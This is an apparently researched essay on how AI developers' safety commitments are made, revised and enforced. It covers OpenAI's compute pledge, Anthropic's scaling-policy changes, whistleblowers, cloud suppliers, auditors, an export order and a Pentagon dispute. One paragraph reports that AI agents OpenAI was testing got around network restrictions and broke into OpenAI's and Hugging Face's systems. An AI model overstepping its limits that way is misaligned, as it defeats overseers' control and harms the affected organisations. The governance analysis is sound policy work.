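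The pledge did not specify how the 20% would be counted. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. If it meant 5% a year of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, and the company's compute tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen to about 0.2% of the total by the fourth year. This ambiguity matters because, as Baker and colleagues pointed out, informal promises often need to be clearly understood to work.

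The outcome fits the condition for a self-enforcing promise, though nobody can measure the gains and losses involved. Chips were scarce, so the gain from using them elsewhere was large. Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its compute, and the shortfall took ten months to become public. OpenAI's customers mostly stayed after it was reported. Losing safety researchers probably hurt the company more, since at least six others had left in the preceding months.

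Control inside the company also mattered. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, which led to the team losing Sutskever, its only member with enough influence to get compute for it. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

### How developers revised their frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

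A safety commitment puts a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals don't make the same one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

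Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard to a model. The revised standard no longer required it to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who thought it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

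Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. And some of the safeguards it would eventually need, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

The new framework separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some commitments with goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to have outside experts review the reports in certain circumstances. In April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

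Anthropic lowered G in the condition by promising less, and it made a breach easier to detect by publishing more. Both changes make the company more likely to keep its word. But the public still lost when the company gave up the promise that would have mattered most in a dangerous situation.

Outsiders who relied on a promise may not care much about the difference between breaking it in secret and withdrawing it openly. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any developer's safety promises. If so, other developers get less benefit from making such promises, even if they have kept their own.

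The framework did change what Anthropic did while the sacrifices it required were manageable. The company credits it with speeding up work on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also delayed training as a precaution against theft, which was a real sacrifice, though a much smaller one than an indefinite pause would be.

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that doesn't can be fined up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI (2026) published a separate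 document in May to show how its practices fit both sets of rules.

Developers could also bind themselves jointly. A company loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too, but each company could then gain a lead by training in secret. A joint promise therefore needs someone to check it even more than a unilateral one does.

### Who could enforce a promise

An enforcer needs to know when a company is breaking its promise, be able to do something about it, and want to. Possible enforcers have very different strengths in meeting these requirements.

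| Enforcer | What it can find out | What it can do | What might hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than any outsider | Warn, or resign together | Valuable shares and loyalty to leaders |
| Compute suppliers | The size and timing of large training runs | Switch off machines | Rent, shares in the developer, contracts |
| Courts and attorneys general | Whatever an investigation or lawsuit uncovers | Fine a company or order it to act | Slow procedure and little technical expertise |
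| Outside auditors | Whatever the company lets them see | Publish a warning or withhold approval | The company pays them |
| National government | Whatever it demands or learns as a customer | Block a model or stop buying | Its own political and military aims |

### Staff

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for that reason. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and would remove it.

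California's 2026 law protects employees who report a danger if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They may go to state or federal officials if they reasonably believe the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Anthropic has expanded its reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might violate its framework.

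Whistleblower protection does much more to inform officials than to give them power over the company. An engineer who learns that the company skipped a test can now tell an official at less risk to her career, but the official still needs the power to act on her report.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's staff had made demands of their own board in 2023. The signatories may have appealed to a government instead because they thought any company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. They did not threaten to resign, so it is unclear from the letter how much they would give up for a slower pace.

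*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused the AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, stayed and said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Both attracted attention, but neither had the power to stop a training run.

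A whistleblower law also cannot help if no employee recognizes the danger. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues noted that engineers had seen some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July.

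### Compute suppliers

Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to fight money laundering. A cloud company could check who its customers are, keep records of large training runs, verify some of the customers' claims about those runs, and cut off customers who break the law. The US Commerce Department had proposed a narrower version in January 2024, which would require providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models.

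Compute suppliers can check part of a safety commitment fairly easily. They already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. They can often distinguish training a model from running one without reading the customer's data. They cannot tell from a bill whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities, or how well. A developer that splits its work among several clouds is also harder for any single supplier to follow.

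A compute supplier can stop a training run but has little reason to do so on the public's behalf. Anthropic's largest suppliers rent it compute, own its shares and sell competing models. A supplier that switched off the machines over a safety concern might be breaking a contract worth more than $100 billion, and nobody could be sure that it wasn't trying to hurt a competitor. Elon Musk's stated right to reclaim SpaceX's compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity raises the same suspicion.

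A law would solve part of the problem if it had a public body make the decision and required every supplier to carry it out. Suppliers would then not need to judge a model's safety or explain their own motives, and the developer couldn't avoid the decision by moving to another cloud provider in the same country.

### Courts and attorneys general

Courts are good at deciding whether a company did something specific by a certain date. A judge can easily tell whether Anthropic published a risk report, but not whether the reasoning in it was sound. The terms that two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI are mostly the kind a court can judge well, since they concern who appoints directors and when the company must give notice.

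Anthropic's stock market listing gave courts another way to hold the company to its safety commitments. A listed company that misleads investors about something important can face claims from shareholders and from the Securities and Exchange Commission. If Anthropic told investors that it had completed tests it had skipped, and its shares fell when the truth came out, the damages could be far larger than California's fine. But investors can recover only their own losses, so they have no claim if the company harms other people while its shares go up. The company can also protect itself from these claims by promising less.

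### Outside auditors

Auditors could see more than a court or supplier and would know better than most officials what to look for. On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until a month later, so the companies would choose their auditors before those standards were settled.

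Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have separately promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. This should help them notice weak tests, which an auditor who reads only the final report might miss. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues stressed that such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop a release.

The larger difficulty is that a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on factories in Gujarat, India, that had to pay private firms to measure their pollution. One group of factories chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the second group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and those factories then reduced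 their pollution. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so auditors who depend on AI developers for work may have even more room to be lenient.

A developer might also need a reason to accept a strict auditor. Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the government license several private bodies to certify developers that opt in. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by people who misused its models.

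In the model of self-enforcing promises, this protection raises V, because a company that lost its certificate would lose the value of the protection every year. If protection from lawsuits were worth another 3 a year, the future in the earlier example would be worth 32 even at a δ of 0.8, slightly more than a gain of 30.

Certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and Ball included safeguards against this. The trade would also leave some victims of misuse without compensation from the developer. It is worthwhile for the public only if certified companies are more careful.

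### The order that withdrew two models

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a release almost immediately. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent it an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

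Anthropic shut both models off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls at the end of June, and Fable returned on 1 July after nineteen days offline.

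The government controlled that decision, if control means getting one's way when others object. It did not need board votes, help from staff or cooperation from suppliers. A company with offices, bank accounts and managers in the United States cannot easily ignore an order that carries criminal penalties.

The order was less effective at getting Anthropic to work carefully. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the controls after the company agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Hart and colleagues thought a contract could not specify this kind of effort. The government could withdraw a model in a day, but it then had to accept a promise almost as vague as those in Anthropic's own framework.

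Outsiders also had difficulty judging the process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. A senior Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

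### The Pentagon's demand

A few months earlier, the same government had used its power to try to make Anthropic loosen its restrictions on military use of Claude, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, let the military use Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

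In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. The restriction also covered defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

On the day Hegseth made his demand, Anthropic published the framework that dropped its pledge to pause. It refused the demand that same week. The condition for a self-enforcing promise may explain why it kept one commitment and not the other. The Pentagon contract was worth about two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, although the loss of business from contractors could have been much larger. With a long pause, the company might have lost its position at the frontier. The two prohibited uses were also much clearer than a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so staff and customers would have noticed at once if Anthropic had given way.

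Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study corporate governance, offered a different explanation in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's structure makes it hard to present a controversial contract as serving the mission, whereas OpenAI can say that its profits pay for its foundation's charitable work. But Anthropic's structure did not prevent it from dropping the pledge to pause, so structure alone cannot explain why it kept its limits on weapons and surveillance but not the pledge. Its leaders may also have cared more about the limits.

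The Pentagon had issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one was unlawful retaliation. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she observed that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after supposedly finding it dangerous. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk.

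Even Anthropic's victory had limited practical effect. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. The appeals court had declined to suspend the restrictions during the case, and the 180 days ran out more than three weeks before the court ruled.

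A customer that dislikes a product's terms can normally stop buying it, but the Pentagon also restricted what its contractors could use. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, argues that the appeals court widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain about the rules. A developer that expects to lose contractors' business over a safeguard has less reason to adopt one. This hold-up by a government discourages investment in safeguards, just as hold-up by a supplier discourages investment in software.

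### Limiting an enforcer that can stop a company

The two cases show that a government strong enough to stop an AI developer can also punish it for being cautious. A statute could limit this power by defining in advance when the government may act, as a loan contract defines a default. But if nobody can define careful testing precisely enough for a contract, a statute against careless testing would have the same problem. Narrow grounds for action would leave the government unable to stop some dangerous models, and broad grounds would let officials act against a company they disliked.

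The law can at least require that the buyer and the regulator be separate agencies. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon was both the customer that wanted the restrictions removed and the authority that decided whether Anthropic was a risk. A separate agency with no use for the product would have had less reason to let a customer's wishes influence that decision.

Another safeguard is to require two independent bodies, such as a regulator and a panel of auditors, to agree. Suppose each wrongly stops a safe model 10% of the time and wrongly allows a dangerous one 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

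| Who can stop a release | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting alone | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two bodies | 19% | 4% |
| Only both together | 1% | 36% |

Requiring both to agree to a stop nearly eliminates wrongful stops but lets through more than a third of the dangerous models. Letting either one order a stop alone lets through fewer dangerous models but causes more wrongful stops.

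The length of a stop can help decide which rule to use. A short stop does limited damage even if it is a mistake. If Fable and Mythos would have earned half of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, the nineteen days without them put about $1.2 billion at risk, and the actual loss was probably much smaller because customers could still use older models. A wrongful stop of a year could ruin a developer with large payments due on its compute. A law could therefore let either body stop a release for a few weeks. Before extending the stop, both bodies would have to agree, publish their reasons and face a quick court hearing.

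This would work less well than the table suggests if both bodies relied on the same information from the developer, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The second opinion would be more useful if auditors had their own access to the models and employees could safely report what the company left out.
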